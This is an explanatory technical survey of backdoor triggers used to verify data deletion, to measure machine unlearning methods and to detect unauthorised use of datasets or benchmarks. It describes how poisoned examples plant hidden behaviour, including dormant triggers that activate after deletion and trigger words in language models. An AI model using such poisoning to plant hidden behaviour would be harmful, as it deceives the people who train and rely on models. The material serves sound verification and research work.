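Variation between users also causes false accusations. A few of the set-aside users had triggers that worked very well on a network that had never trained on their data. Sommer and colleagues think these triggers resembled those of other users with the same target label. In an appendix, they treat two four-pixel triggers as too similar if they share at least three pixels. Only about one in 5 million random pairs of triggers on a 28 × 28 image would overlap that much, so such overlaps can't explain several clashes among at most a few thousand users. Looser similarities must matter too, for instance because convolutional networks often respond to a pattern that has moved slightly.

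A user whose trigger clashes with someone else's would almost certainly accuse an honest company, and sending more queries would only make the user more confident. Sommer and colleagues recommend that each user plant several triggers with different target labels and rely on the one with the lowest success rate. The user would then falsely accuse an honest company only if all of their triggers clashed with someone else's.

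#### Each user has enough data

The test depends heavily on the number of marked examples. In one experiment, the researchers removed a random share of the marked CIFAR-10 images before training. With half removed, leaving about 24 per user, p was still 80.6%. With 70% removed, leaving about 14, p fell to 25.2%, and the test failed 80% of the time to detect a company that had kept the data.

The test was also tried on EMNIST with only one participating user. With 50 marked images, the trigger worked 48.3% of the time and the probability of a miss was 3%. With 100, the trigger worked 77.5% of the time and the probability of a miss fell to about 4 in 100 million. Someone who has uploaded only five photographs can't run this test without other users.

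More users are needed if the company trains with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one record can affect the model. On EMNIST with a fairly strong privacy setting (ε = 2), ten users sharing a backdoor did no better than chance, while 30 achieved a success rate of 51.7% and 50 achieved 87.7%. A failed test would not be alarming, because such training is meant to keep the model from depending much on any one person's data. The users would also find out in step 3 that their trigger didn't work.

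#### The answers are independent

The binomial formula assumes that queries are independent and equally likely to activate the trigger. But all the queries go to one trained model, which may have learned the trigger unusually well or badly by chance, as happened when Pallakonda and colleagues changed only the random seed. Sending more queries gives a better estimate of how often the trigger works in that model, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by variation between training runs.

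This matters most if the company retrains the model between the two rounds of queries. Suppose it retrains on the full dataset, including the user's data, and the new model happens to learn the trigger poorly. Then the value of p from step 3 no longer applies, and the user may wrongly conclude that the company deleted the data. A user's test images may also resemble one another, in which case 30 of them carry less information than 30 independent ones.

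#### The company does not know who is asking

The calculation assumes that the company answers everyone's queries from the same model in the same way. Sommer and colleagues therefore require users to send their queries anonymously, for example through the Tor network. If the service needs a login, participants can query it for one another.

Trigger-based checks also assume that users can alter their data before handing it over. This excludes people whose data a company collected without asking, and anyone who thinks of checking only after the model exists. In *EVE*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) criticise these checks for requiring the user to take part in the model's initial training.

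#### The trigger does not fade

To test how much further training weakens a trigger, Sommer and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks for four more epochs on 3,840 new clean images, a tenth of the size of the original training set. The trigger's success rate fell only slightly, and by less than under the backdoor defences. A commercial model might go through much more training than this in a year. The researchers advise users to measure p shortly before asking for deletion and to run the test soon afterwards. Long-term users can also upload new marked examples to refresh the trigger.

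#### No copies remain

A company can delete everything in a user's account and still have the same pictures from another source. *Data Duplication* (2025) studies this problem when people deliberately plant copies of data to disrupt unlearning. It reports that a CIFAR-10 network retrained from scratch without the data named in the deletion request still gave the target label for 99.6% of triggered images, because duplicates had stayed in the training set.

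The deletion test would almost certainly lead to a false accusation against this company, which had done exactly what the user asked. The limit on false accusations doesn't cover this case, because q describes a model that was never trained on the trigger. In the scenario with a regulator, Sommer and colleagues suggest that participants could upload marked images through several accounts. Those participants would have to request deletion from every account before running the test.

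### Later designs

Researchers have since changed the trigger, the setting and the signal that the user looks for. Xue and colleagues note that none of the resulting methods formally guarantees that unlearning has taken place. The theorem in *Athena* bounds the error of a statistical test of a model's outputs, which is weaker assurance than a proof about the model itself.

#### Less visible triggers

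Anyone who looks closely can spot four bright pixels or a wrong label. *Verifying in the Dark* (2024) instead uses invisible triggers, and aims to prevent providers from forging evidence of deletion while keeping retraining efficient and the service accurate. An invisible trigger makes the marked examples harder for the provider to single out, but it may also be harder for the network to learn.

*TruVRF* (2024) raises two other objections to trigger-based checks. Backdoor defences make the checks less accurate, and their yes-or-no results don't show how much of the data the company has removed. TruVRF instead fine-tunes the model on the data in question and measures how much its parameters change. This requires access to the parameters, which users of a commercial service rarely have.

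#### Federated learning

In federated learning, participants such as hospitals each train a copy of a shared model on their own data and send only the updated parameters to a central server, which combines them into a new shared model. A participant that leaves may want the server to remove its contribution.

*VeriFi* (2022) compares several ways for a participant to mark the shared model before leaving. In one, adapted from the backdoor method, the participant fine-tunes its local copy on triggered data, uploads the result, and later checks whether the shared model still responds to the trigger. The participant has more control than a user who uploads photographs, because it does the training itself and can see the shared model's parameters. But the server combines its update with those of the other participants, which can weaken the model's response to the trigger.

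VeriFi also proposes a marker that needs no trigger. The participant picks some of its own examples on which the shared model's loss varies a lot, and fine-tunes its copy until the loss on them varies less. If the server then removes the participant's contribution, the variation should quickly return.

#### Signals that appear after deletion

In the original test, a trigger that stops working is a sign that the provider deleted the data, but fading or a backdoor defence can have the same effect. In some later designs, a new behaviour appears only after the provider has removed the data.

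In the cat-and-dog classifier, the planter can add yellow squares to some dog pictures and label them "cat", which raises the weight of the square. The planter also adds yellow squares to other dog pictures but labels them "dog", which lowers the weight again. While both groups are in the training set, the square has little effect. If the company retrains without the second group, the weight rises and the model begins to label dogs with squares "cat".

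DuplexGuard, one of the methods Xue and colleagues describe, pairs each set of examples the user may want to delete with a second set that stays in the training data. The trigger on the second set does nothing until the company removes the first set. In another method, IndirectVerify, the user makes small changes to one example so that it affects how the model classifies a second, related example. If the company removes the first example, the model's prediction for the second should change. This method can check a single example, whereas *Athena* needs dozens, but the user has to upload a lot of extra data that will remain in the model.

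*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) studies the same mechanism used as an attack and includes two controls. When the researchers left out the examples that suppress the trigger, the trigger was already effective before any unlearning, so those examples kept it dormant. Unlearning the same number of random clean examples lowered ordinary accuracy about as much as unlearning the suppressing examples did. The loss of accuracy is therefore a side effect of the unlearning method and can't show that the company removed the right data.

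A backdoor that appears after a deletion request is better evidence of deletion than one that disappears, because fading is unlikely to make a backdoor appear. If none appears, the company may have ignored the request, or the trigger may have been too weak to begin with. The design also harms an honest company, because complying with the request leaves a working backdoor in its model.

#### Marks that cover the user's ordinary data

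With *Athena*, a user adds a backdoor trigger to half of their data and leaves the rest unchanged. If the company retrains the model without any of this data, the new model learns from neither half. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SMS* that trigger checks are suitable only for this kind of exact unlearning. With an approximate method, the model may stop responding to the trigger long before it loses what it learned from the unchanged half.

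Their alternative adds a small user-specific pattern, or seed, to ordinary examples and keeps the labels correct. A model can usually learn to predict correct labels without learning the seed, so the company trains it at the same time on a second task that makes it encode the whole image, including the seed. The user then trains a separate classifier to recognise traces of the seed in the model's outputs. The company has to agree to the second task, whereas the original test works without its cooperation.

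WaterDrum applies a similar idea to language models. In its method, the data owner uses a private key to add a statistical watermark to all of their text before anyone trains on it. A model trained on the text produces output with traces of the watermark, which the owner can detect with the key. The traces should vanish after successful unlearning. Since the watermark runs through the whole text, there is no separate set of planted examples that a company could remove while keeping the rest.

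## Using triggers to measure unlearning methods

Researchers who study unlearning methods can run a stricter test than users of a photo service can. They own the model, know every planted example, and can usually train a second network without those examples for comparison. They already know that the unlearning procedure ran, and want to measure how well it worked.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that, with ordinary data, a network's accuracy on the forget set is a poor guide to whether unlearning has worked. If the forget set contains every image of one class, a network retrained without it should get those images wrong. If it contains random images, the retrained network should still get most of them right, because it has learned from similar ones. A trigger avoids this problem, because a network retrained without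 the planted examples should ignore it.

### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Plant a trigger in some of the training images.
2. Train a network on all the data and check that the trigger works.
3. Choose a forget set, which may contain all the planted examples or only some of them.
4. Run the unlearning method on the trained network. Most methods also use the retain set, which is all the training data outside the forget set.
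5. Test the resulting network on new images, with and without the trigger.

Step 5 gives the trigger success rate, clean accuracy and triggered accuracy, which is the probability that the network gives a triggered image its true label. To show why one score is not enough, the next table gives all three, in per cent, for five idealised networks on a task with ten equally common classes.

| Network after unlearning | Trigger success | Triggered accuracy | Clean accuracy |
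|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the trigger | 10 | 90 | 90 |
| Detects the trigger, then guesses | 10 | 10 | 90 |
| Guesses on every image | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Still obeys the trigger | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Gives the target label for every image | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The first three networks all have a trigger success rate of 10%. Even the network that ignores the trigger has this rate, because a tenth of the test images belong to the target class. Only triggered accuracy distinguishes the first network from the second, which still responds to the trigger but in a new way.

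### Methods that receive every planted example

The easiest version of the test gives the unlearning method all the planted examples. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025) ran this version in *MUBox* as part of a comparison of 23 unlearning methods. They put a 4 × 4 patch in the corner of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the training set, and relabelled them as one class. A network retrained without these images had a trigger success rate of about 10%, as expected.

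Most of the methods also lowered the trigger success rate substantially and kept clean accuracy high, with five exceptions. FCS preserved clean accuracy but left a trigger success rate of 35%, and MSG, CT and NIU also left a high rate. L-CODEC made the network useless by causing it to give the target label for nearly every image, like the last network in the table. Its trigger success rate was close to 100% and its clean accuracy was 10%.

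Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with flipped labels instead of a trigger. They swapped labels between pairs of classes, so that some images from class 0 were labeled 9 and some from class 9 were labeled 0. With 2,500 flipped images, FCS and NIU were among the most effective methods, although both had failed to remove the trigger. Several methods that had removed the trigger did badly on this test. They restored accuracy on new images, but the network still gave many flipped training images their wrong labels.

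The difference probably comes from how a network learns the two kinds of error. Planted examples share a trigger and push the weights in a consistent direction, so a method that reverses this push for some of them weakens the rule for all of them. Flipped images have no common mark, and a large network may memorise many of them separately. A method's score on triggers is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on other wrong data, and even weaker evidence of how well it will work on correct data.

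### Why retraining fails when planted examples remain

A company that discovers poisoned data will rarely find all of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) study how to remove the effect of all the bad data when the forget set contains only some of it. They call this task corrective unlearning. They assume the company has carefully inspected a random sample of its data, so the examples it has identified are a random subset of the planted ones.

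The main experiments used 500 poisoned training images, 1% of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Each image had a few pixels turned white in the bottom right corner and was relabelled as class 0. The share of poisoned images identified to the unlearning method varied from 10% to 100%. Methods are judged by how much of the poisoned data they need before accuracy on images with the trigger comes close, say within a tenth, to the accuracy of a model retrained without any of it.

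Retraining without the identified examples did not improve triggered accuracy when less than 80% of the planted images had been identified, and even 80% was not enough to remove the trigger's effect. With 80% removed, 100 planted images remain among about 49,600, or 0.2% of the data. Deletion tests by Sommer and colleagues suggest why 100 images can keep the trigger working. On CIFAR-10, they found that 48 planted images per user were enough for a reliable trigger, while about 14 were too few. Their triggers and networks were different, but these figures suggest that retraining should start to help only once the number of planted images left is down to a few dozen.

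Goel and colleagues also tested swapped classes, which they call interclass confusion. In CIFAR-10, they labelled half of the cats "dog" and half of the dogs "cat". Retraining improved steadily as they identified more of the wrong labels, because removing some of them leaves the correct labels in the majority. Of 5,000 cat pictures, 2,500 have the wrong label. If the company finds and removes half of these, 1,250 wrong labels remain alongside 2,500 correct ones. Partial removal doesn't have this effect on a trigger, because every remaining image that carries it has the target label.

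Methods designed to imitate retraining with less computation had the same weakness. Fine-tuning the network on the retain set did little to weaken the trigger's effect, since that set still contained planted examples. Scrub alternates between pushing the network's outputs away from the original ones on the forget set and keeping them close on the retain set. It did somewhat better but still poorly. Bad Teacher trains the network to imitate a randomly initialised one on the forget set. This can stop the network giving the target label, but random answers are no closer to the true labels, and the network's accuracy on triggered inputs was poor.

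Whether retraining has failed depends on the goal of unlearning. Retraining still removes the influence of the forget set exactly, by definition, because the new network never saw those examples. The trigger works because of other planted examples that nobody asked to remove. This network would satisfy a privacy regulator checking a deletion request, but not a company trying to repair a poisoned model. To measure how well a method removes the influence of a partial forget set, researchers should compare it with a network retrained on the same remaining data, including the leftover planted examples, for which a high trigger success rate is the correct result.

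### How Selective Synaptic Dampening removes a trigger

One method in the comparison, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), restored triggered accuracy with only 10% of the planted examples identified. Foster and colleagues, who published it in 2023, wanted to avoid retraining altogether. SSD changes the weights in three steps:

1. For each parameter, estimate how sensitive the loss is to it, once on the forget set and once on the retain set.
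2. Divide the first figure by the second to get the parameter's relative importance, r.
3. If r is above a chosen threshold, divide the parameter by an amount proportional to r. Leave all other parameters alone.

Suppose each parameter with r above a threshold of 10 is divided by r/10. A parameter with r = 5 stays the same, and one with r = 800 is divided by 80.

The method succeeds where retraining fails because it does not train on the retain set, so the network cannot relearn the trigger from the planted images left there. Those images also hardly affect the calculation. With 10% identified, 450 planted images remain in a retain set of 49,950. If a parameter matters only for the trigger and each sensitivity is an average per image, r is still about 111. The 50 identified images are enough to find such parameters because the network uses the same ones for every planted image.

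This explanation holds only if the trigger's effect is concentrated in a few parameters. Goel and colleagues checked this by plotting r for every parameter. A few parameters had values as high as about 800 with the trigger, but none reached 200 with swapped classes. This suggests that the confusion between cats and dogs was spread over many weights that also served other purposes. SSD did nothing to correct the swapped classes.

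SSD also lowered clean accuracy by 8.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.3 on CIFAR-100, while every other method left it unchanged or slightly higher. By the strict definition of unlearning, SSD's result is therefore far from a retrained network, even though both may ignore the trigger.

Part of this loss of accuracy may come from how the researchers chose the threshold. A company doesn't know the true labels of the planted images, so it cannot tune a method by measuring triggered accuracy. Goel and colleagues instead gave equal weight to accuracy on validation images and to the fraction of the forget set whose predicted class had changed. Because this rule counts any changed prediction, right or wrong, it can select a threshold that greatly reduces accuracy if enough predictions change.

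In the same trigger test on PCam, a set of microscope images with or without cancer, SSD again worked when few of the planted examples had been identified. Scrub did much better than before, because with only two classes, pushing a network away from the wrong answer pushes it towards the right one. A method's success on a two-class task may therefore be weak evidence of how well it works on tasks with more classes.

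### Unlearning without the forget set

Most unlearning methods need the forget set, so a company has to keep data that someone has asked it to delete until the method has run. Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, avoid this with a method called RELOAD. At the end of training, the company saves the gradient of the total loss over all the data. The total loss is a sum over examples, so after deleting the forget set the company can recover that set's share by subtraction:

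gradient on the forget set = saved gradient − gradient on the retain set

RELOAD takes one step that raises the loss on the forget set. It then resets parameters whose gradient on the forget set is small compared with the saved gradient, on the theory that training has fitted these parameters closely to the deleted examples. Finally, it fine-tunes the network on the retain set.

Newatia and colleagues tested RELOAD on the corrective task with 100, 500 or 1,000 planted images. On CIFAR-10 with 100 planted images, RELOAD had high triggered accuracy at every identified share, including 10%, where many other methods did poorly. The next table shows the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, for both their runs and the earlier runs with 500 planted images. Each figure is an average over ten identified shares.

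| Method | CIFAR-10, Goel and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Newatia and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Goel and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Newatia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | +0.8 | +1.3 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| Fine-tuning | +1.0 | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.3 |
| Scrub | +0.7 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Bad Teacher | +0.3 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| SSD | −8.9 | −14.0 | −3.3 | 0.0 |
| RELOAD | – | −8.1 | – | −13.2 |

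RELOAD lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about 8 points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100, and the losses were nearly the same with 100 and 1,000 planted images. A company would have to decide whether removing the trigger justifies that loss. In the runs with 500 planted images, RELOAD took 25% to 29% as long as retraining, compared with 4% to 6% for SSD.

It is also unclear why RELOAD's last step doesn't get the trigger working again, since that step trains on the planted examples that nobody has identified. Perhaps the network never fully recovers from the reset. Its low clean accuracy fits this explanation, as do the experiments of Cinà and colleagues, in which networks with less training responded less to a trigger. Fine-tuning for longer would help to test this. If the trigger started working again as clean accuracy recovered, the method would only have delayed the problem.

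The two sets of runs disagree in places. SSD lost an average of 14 points on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 23, so it ruined some networks and barely affected others. On CIFAR-100, its average change was 0.00 with no variation, which suggests that it didn't alter those networks. Bad Teacher did poorly on triggers in the 2024 comparison but beat RELOAD on CIFAR-100 in the 2026 one. Both comparisons used the same attack and datasets, so the disagreement probably comes from differences in settings or network design. Rankings from a single study should therefore be treated with some caution.

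### Planted data that has no trigger

Pawelczyk and colleagues reached a more pessimistic result than Li and colleagues, although they too gave each method every planted example. They tested eight methods on images and text with a wider range of attacks:

- In the targeted attack, small changes to training images make the network misclassify one particular test image. That image carries no trigger.
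- The indiscriminate attack aims to lower accuracy on everything. The attacker first finds weights that perform badly, then alters training images so that the gradient at those weights is zero and training can settle there.
- The backdoor attack uses a trigger word in a language model.
- The Gaussian attack adds random noise to training images or text inputs and leaves their labels correct. It hardly affects accuracy, but it leaves a measurable trace of each planted example.

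The Gaussian attack is the most useful of these for measurement. The tester draws a separate noise pattern ξ for each planted example, with standard deviation ε, and keeps a record of it. After training, the tester takes the original input without the noise and calculates g, the gradient of the loss with respect to that input. For an image, this shows how the loss would change if each pixel changed slightly. The score for the example is

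I = (ξ · g) / (ε × the length of g)

If the model has never seen ξ, the noise and the gradient are independent. The score then follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), because it measures random noise along one fixed direction. Training on the noisy example makes the gradient depend on the noise, and the average score rises above zero. After perfect unlearning, scores for the planted noise should have the same distribution as scores for freshly drawn noise.

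Suppose an unlearning method leaves the planted noise patterns with an average score of 0.2. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of fresh noise patterns would flag only 1.7% of the planted ones, so a single example's score is almost no evidence of whether the model still depends on it. But the average over 500 fresh patterns would be within 0.09 of zero 95% of the time, so an average of 0.2 over 500 planted ones would be strong evidence that the model still depends on the planted data. This test needs only one trained model, whereas accurate tests on unaltered examples can require hundreds.

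None of the eight methods undid all the attacks, even with a relatively large computing budget. The best method depended on the attack and the task. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that these methods currently offer little advantage over retraining.

This does not contradict the results from MUBox. A method can remove an obvious patch with a wrong label and still fail on small changes to correctly labelled images, which give it no single rule to reverse. The studies also differ in how much of the planted data they handed over:

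| Study | Planted data | Share handed over | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Trigger | All | Most methods removed it |
| Goel and colleagues | Trigger | 10% to 100% | SSD worked at 10%; retraining needed over 80% |
| Newatia and colleagues | Trigger | 10% to 100% | RELOAD worked at 10%, with a large loss of accuracy |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Four attacks, one with a trigger | All | No method undid every attack |

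### Language models

There is much less evidence of this kind for language models. Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned a model to judge whether a text is positive or negative for their backdoor attack. They chose an ordinary word, such as "Disney", as the trigger and altered the answer in every training example that contained it. Their score was the share of test prompts containing the trigger for which the model gave the planted answer.

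Results are harder to interpret when the trigger is an ordinary word than when it is an invented one. Removing the planted examples leaves no texts about Disney in the fine-tuning data, so a model retrained on that data may judge such texts a little less accurately than others. An unlearned model should therefore match the retrained model's score on Disney prompts, which may differ from the retrained model's score on other prompts.

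Newatia and colleagues also used RELOAD to make language models forget facts about fictional authors. The method worked for 1% of the authors. At 5% and 10%, the models still forgot the facts but became much less useful at other tasks. These experiments used no trigger, so they do not show whether RELOAD would remove a backdoor from a language model.

### What a low trigger success rate can hide

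An unlearning method may teach the network to suppress the planted answer without removing what the network learned. Training on examples that contradict the planted behaviour, which weakened Souly and colleagues' German trigger, might work this way. A network that detects the trigger and guesses would not reach high accuracy on triggered inputs, but one that has learned to override the trigger and give the correct answer could.

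A tester could check whether an unlearned network retains traces of the trigger rule by fine-tuning both it and a network that never saw the trigger on a few new poisoned examples. If the unlearned network learns the trigger much faster, some of the old rule has probably survived.

General damage to a network can also look like forgetting. In a MUBox test without triggers, the forget set was 1,000 images that were easy for the original network. A retrained network still classified 93.1% of them correctly. After unlearning with CT, the network classified only 58.8% correctly, but its accuracy on new images had also dropped, from 93.2% to 65.1%. In tests with a trigger, a useful control is to run the same method on an equal number of random clean images. If this lowers the trigger success rate just as much, the method is not targeting the planted examples.

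Finally, the trigger may be dormant, as it was in Hu and colleagues' language models before fine-tuning. A developer who tested such a model only at that stage could mistake the low attack success rate for evidence that unlearning had worked.

An attacker can cause this deliberately. In *Hidden Poison*, Di, Douglas and colleagues describe an attacker who adds a few crafted examples that together have almost no effect on the model's predictions, then asks for some of them to be deleted. If the deleted examples had been suppressing a trigger, an unlearning method that perfectly imitated retraining would raise the trigger success rate.

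## Detecting that a model was trained on a marked dataset

The owner of a published dataset usually doesn't know what a stranger's model trained on, whereas someone measuring an unlearning method knows that the model trained on the planted examples. Many datasets are free for research but not for commercial use, and a company that breaks these terms is unlikely to publish its training data or weights. The owner can only send the model inputs and read its answers.

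Li, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Open-sourced Dataset Protection via Backdoor Watermarking*, proposed planting a backdoor in a dataset before release, then testing suspect models for it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Ownership in the Era of Large Language Models*, sort ways of protecting a dataset by how much they change the data. Some leave the data unchanged and look for traces of it in the model's behaviour. Planting a backdoor changes the data, but less than methods that alter it so heavily that unauthorised users get little out of it.

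### How an owner marks a dataset and tests a model

The full procedure comes from Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Black-box Dataset Ownership Verification via Backdoor Watermarking*. It has five steps:

1. Pick a trigger and a target label. Add the trigger to some of the examples (a tenth, in their experiments) and change their labels to the target label.
2. Release this marked dataset instead of the original.
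3. When a suspect model appears, pick m ordinary test images that don't belong to the target class.
4. Send the model each image twice, with and without the trigger, and note the probability it gives the target label each time.
5. Use a paired t-test to decide whether the trigger raises this probability by more than a chosen margin τ.

They set three requirements for a mark. It must be harmless, meaning that a model trained on the marked data is nearly as accurate on clean inputs as one trained on the original data. It must be distinctive, meaning that these two models give clearly different predictions on triggered inputs. And it must be stealthy, so that people who want to misuse the dataset don't notice it. They define the first two with formulas that have adjustable limits, but only describe stealth in words, for example as marking few examples and making them look natural.

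Here is the test on four photographs of dogs, with a yellow square as the trigger and "cat" as the target label:

| Photograph | Probability of "cat" without the square | With the square | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

The average rise is 0.90, and the standard deviation of the four rises is 0.069. With a margin of 0.2, the test statistic is

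t = (0.90 − 0.2) / (0.069/√4) ≈ 20

If the true average rise were only 0.2, a value this large would occur about once in 7,600 tests. Comparing each photograph with itself removes differences between photographs that are unrelated to the square.

Li, Zhu and colleagues used 100 images and a margin of 0.2. In one experiment, they marked CIFAR-10 with a line as the trigger and trained a ResNet-18 on it. The network's clean accuracy was 91.93%, compared with 92.13% for a network trained on the original data. The trigger success rate was 99.66%. The trigger raised the probability of the target label by 0.98 on average, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁷. They ran two controls, testing the marked network with a different trigger and an unmarked network with the owner's trigger. In both, the probability hardly changed and the p-value was 1.

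The figure of 10⁻⁸⁷ shows that this particular network responds to the trigger, which was already clear from the success rate. It is not the probability of a false accusation. To conclude that the network was trained on the dataset, the owner also has to know that networks trained on other data don't respond to the trigger, and the evidence for that comes from a small number of unmarked networks.

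The trigger doesn't have to work every time. If W is the trigger success rate and b is the rate the owner has to beat, the test succeeds when

√(m − 1) × (W − b) > t* × √(W(1 − W))

where t* is the critical value from the t-distribution, about 1.66 for 100 images and a 5% significance level. Suppose an ordinary image gets a target-label probability of at most 0.05. Adding the margin of 0.2 gives b = 0.25, and a success rate of about 33% is then enough. In the 2020 experiments, one network trained on marked German road signs had a trigger success rate of only 74%, but the test still found the mark in all 100 repetitions.

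The procedure also worked on film reviews, encyclopedia entries and graphs, but it sometimes reduced a model's accuracy. On a dataset of graphs built from Reddit discussions, one network's accuracy fell from 51.6% to 45.0%.

Many services return only a label. For these, Li, Zhu and colleagues use a test that ranks the class numbers, and they advise dataset owners to pick a target label from the middle of the numbering. Because the numbering is arbitrary, the test discards information. On ImageNet with 200 classes, it gave a p-value of only 0.014 for one network, even though the trigger success rate was 95.9%. Counting how often the network returned the target label, as Sommer and colleagues do in their deletion test, would have given much stronger evidence, because random guessing would produce that label about once in 200 queries.

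### Checking for one person's data

A person who has posted photographs online may want to know whether a company trained a model on them before deciding whether to demand deletion. *Membership Inference via Backdooring* (Hu, Salcic and colleagues, 2022) adapts the trigger test to this case. Most of the training set belongs to other people, so the mark has to work when a much smaller fraction of the data is poisoned.

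On CIFAR-10, one contributor marked 50 of the 50,000 training images with a faint 3 × 3 white square and changed their labels. After training, the contributor sent the network 30 triggered images and counted hits. The same formula, with b set to 1/10, the rate for guessing among ten classes, gives a threshold of 23.3%, which means at least eight hits.

| Dataset | Marked examples | Training examples | Threshold | Success if the data was used | Success if not |
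|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 50 | 50,000 | 23.3% | 39.6% | 9.9% |
| Location-30 (places visited) | 8 | 4,008 | 14.1% | 68.9% | 0.9% |
| Purchase-100 (shopping records) | 157 | 157,859 | 10.7% | 87.2% | 0.1% |

When the contributor's data had no marks, the CIFAR-10 network gave the target label for 9.8% of triggered images if it was trained without that data and 9.9% if it was trained with it. The difference in the table therefore comes from the marks.

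At a success rate of 39.6%, a contributor who sends 30 images has about a 5% chance of getting fewer than eight hits and missing the misuse. But the success rate depended heavily on the target label, ranging from 26.6% to 56.6% across five randomly chosen labels. Hu, Salcic and colleagues count all five as successes because they exceed the threshold, but at 26.6% a contributor would miss the misuse about 43% of the time. More queries or a better trigger would help. Five randomly generated trigger patterns all had success rates above 87%.

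The test also worked when ten people contributed data to the same training set, each with their own trigger and target label. People with too few examples for the test could share a trigger, but the test would then show only that the company had used data from the group.

In *Hide in Plain Sight* (2024), the dataset owner makes the marks harder to spot by using clean-label planting with a trigger optimised for this purpose. The owner can also make the trigger stronger in test queries than in the training data, since companies rarely inspect queries as closely as training examples.

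### A marked benchmark for language models

A benchmark is a published set of questions for comparing models. If a model has trained on the questions and answers, its score no longer shows how well it handles new problems. Training on a benchmark in this way is called test set contamination. Some developers may do it deliberately, but it also happens by accident when a benchmark ends up in training text collected from the web.

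In *DyePack*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much training on a benchmark's questions can raise a model's score. On part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with ten options per question, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 16.1%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. After one epoch of fine-tuning on the same questions, it scored 47.5%.

They then replaced a tenth of the questions with marked ones. Each marked question ended with a short phrase, such as "Trust your intuition—select one!", and was labeled with the target option, whether or not that option was correct. The model chose the target option on 9.2% of the marked questions before fine-tuning and on 97.5% after one epoch.

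However, one trigger isn't enough to conclude that a model was trained on the dataset, because many models favour a particular option when they are unsure. A model that tends to answer A will seem to have learned the mark if A happens to be the target. With ten options and a target picked at random, this could happen to one clean model in ten, and asking more questions with the same trigger wouldn't reduce that risk.

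#### Several triggers with random targets

The name DyePack comes from the packs of dye that banks hide among banknotes to stain stolen money. The benchmark's owner takes these steps:

1. Divide all possible answers into K groups. For a multiple-choice benchmark, each option is a group.
2. Write B different trigger phrases and add each one to its own set of questions.
3. For each trigger, draw one of the K groups at random, with equal chances and independently of the other draws. This group is the trigger's target.
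4. Give the marked questions answers from their trigger's target group, mix them with the ordinary questions, and release the benchmark.
5. When testing a model, find the group it chooses most often for each trigger. If this is the trigger's target, count a match.

The owner flags the model as contaminated if the number of matches reaches a threshold. Because each match is based on the model's most common answer, a contaminated model can match a trigger even if it follows that trigger only some of the time.

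#### Why the false positive rate is exact

For a clean model, the number of matches follows a binomial distribution with B trials and a success probability of 1/K. The proof has three steps:

1. Take any clean model and write down its most common answer group for each trigger. Call these K₁, K₂, …, K_B. The model never saw the targets, so these groups would have been the same whatever the owner had drawn.
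2. The target T₁ is equally likely to be any of the K groups. The probability that it equals K₁ is therefore 1/K, whichever group K₁ is. The same holds for every other trigger.
3. The owner drew the targets independently, so the matches are independent too. The total is a count of B independent events that each have probability 1/K, which is the definition of Binomial(B, 1/K).

The only randomness in the proof comes from the owner's draw, so the proof needs no assumptions about how the model behaves. For example, a model that answers A to every question has a one in ten chance of matching the answer drawn for each trigger, and it would match all eight only if the owner had drawn A eight times.

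The probability that a clean model gets at least k matches is

Σ (from i = k to B) C(B, i) × (1/K)^i × (1 − 1/K)^(B−i)

With eight triggers and ten groups, the probability of seven or more matches is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000072 + 0.00000001 = 0.00000073

or 7.3 in 10 million. These are the values for other thresholds:

| Matches out of 8 | Probability for a clean model |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 57% |
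| 2 or more | 19% |
| 3 or more | 3.8% |
| 4 or more | 0.5% |
| 5 or more | 0.04% |
| 6 or more | 0.002% |
| 7 or more | 0.00007% |

A clean model has about a 38% chance of exactly one match, so a single match is no reason for suspicion.

The guarantee applies to each model separately. All models are tested against the same eight targets, so if the draw picked option A often, several clean models that often answer A could all get high counts. This does not change the average number of false accusations. Testing 1,000 clean models with a threshold of seven would produce 0.0007 false accusations on average.

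#### Results for five models

Cheng and colleagues tested five open models with seven to eight billion parameters. They fine-tuned a copy of each for one epoch on the marked benchmark and compared it with the original. These are the matches out of eight:

| Model | MMLU-Pro, fine-tuned | MMLU-Pro, original | Big-Bench-Hard, fine-tuned | Big-Bench-Hard, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
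| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Gemma-7B | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A threshold of seven separates the two groups of models on MMLU-Pro. On Big-Bench-Hard, which has seven answer groups here, a threshold of eight separates them with a false positive rate of 1.7 in 10 million. Some of the original models may have seen the public MMLU-Pro questions, but this doesn't affect the test because those questions have no marks.

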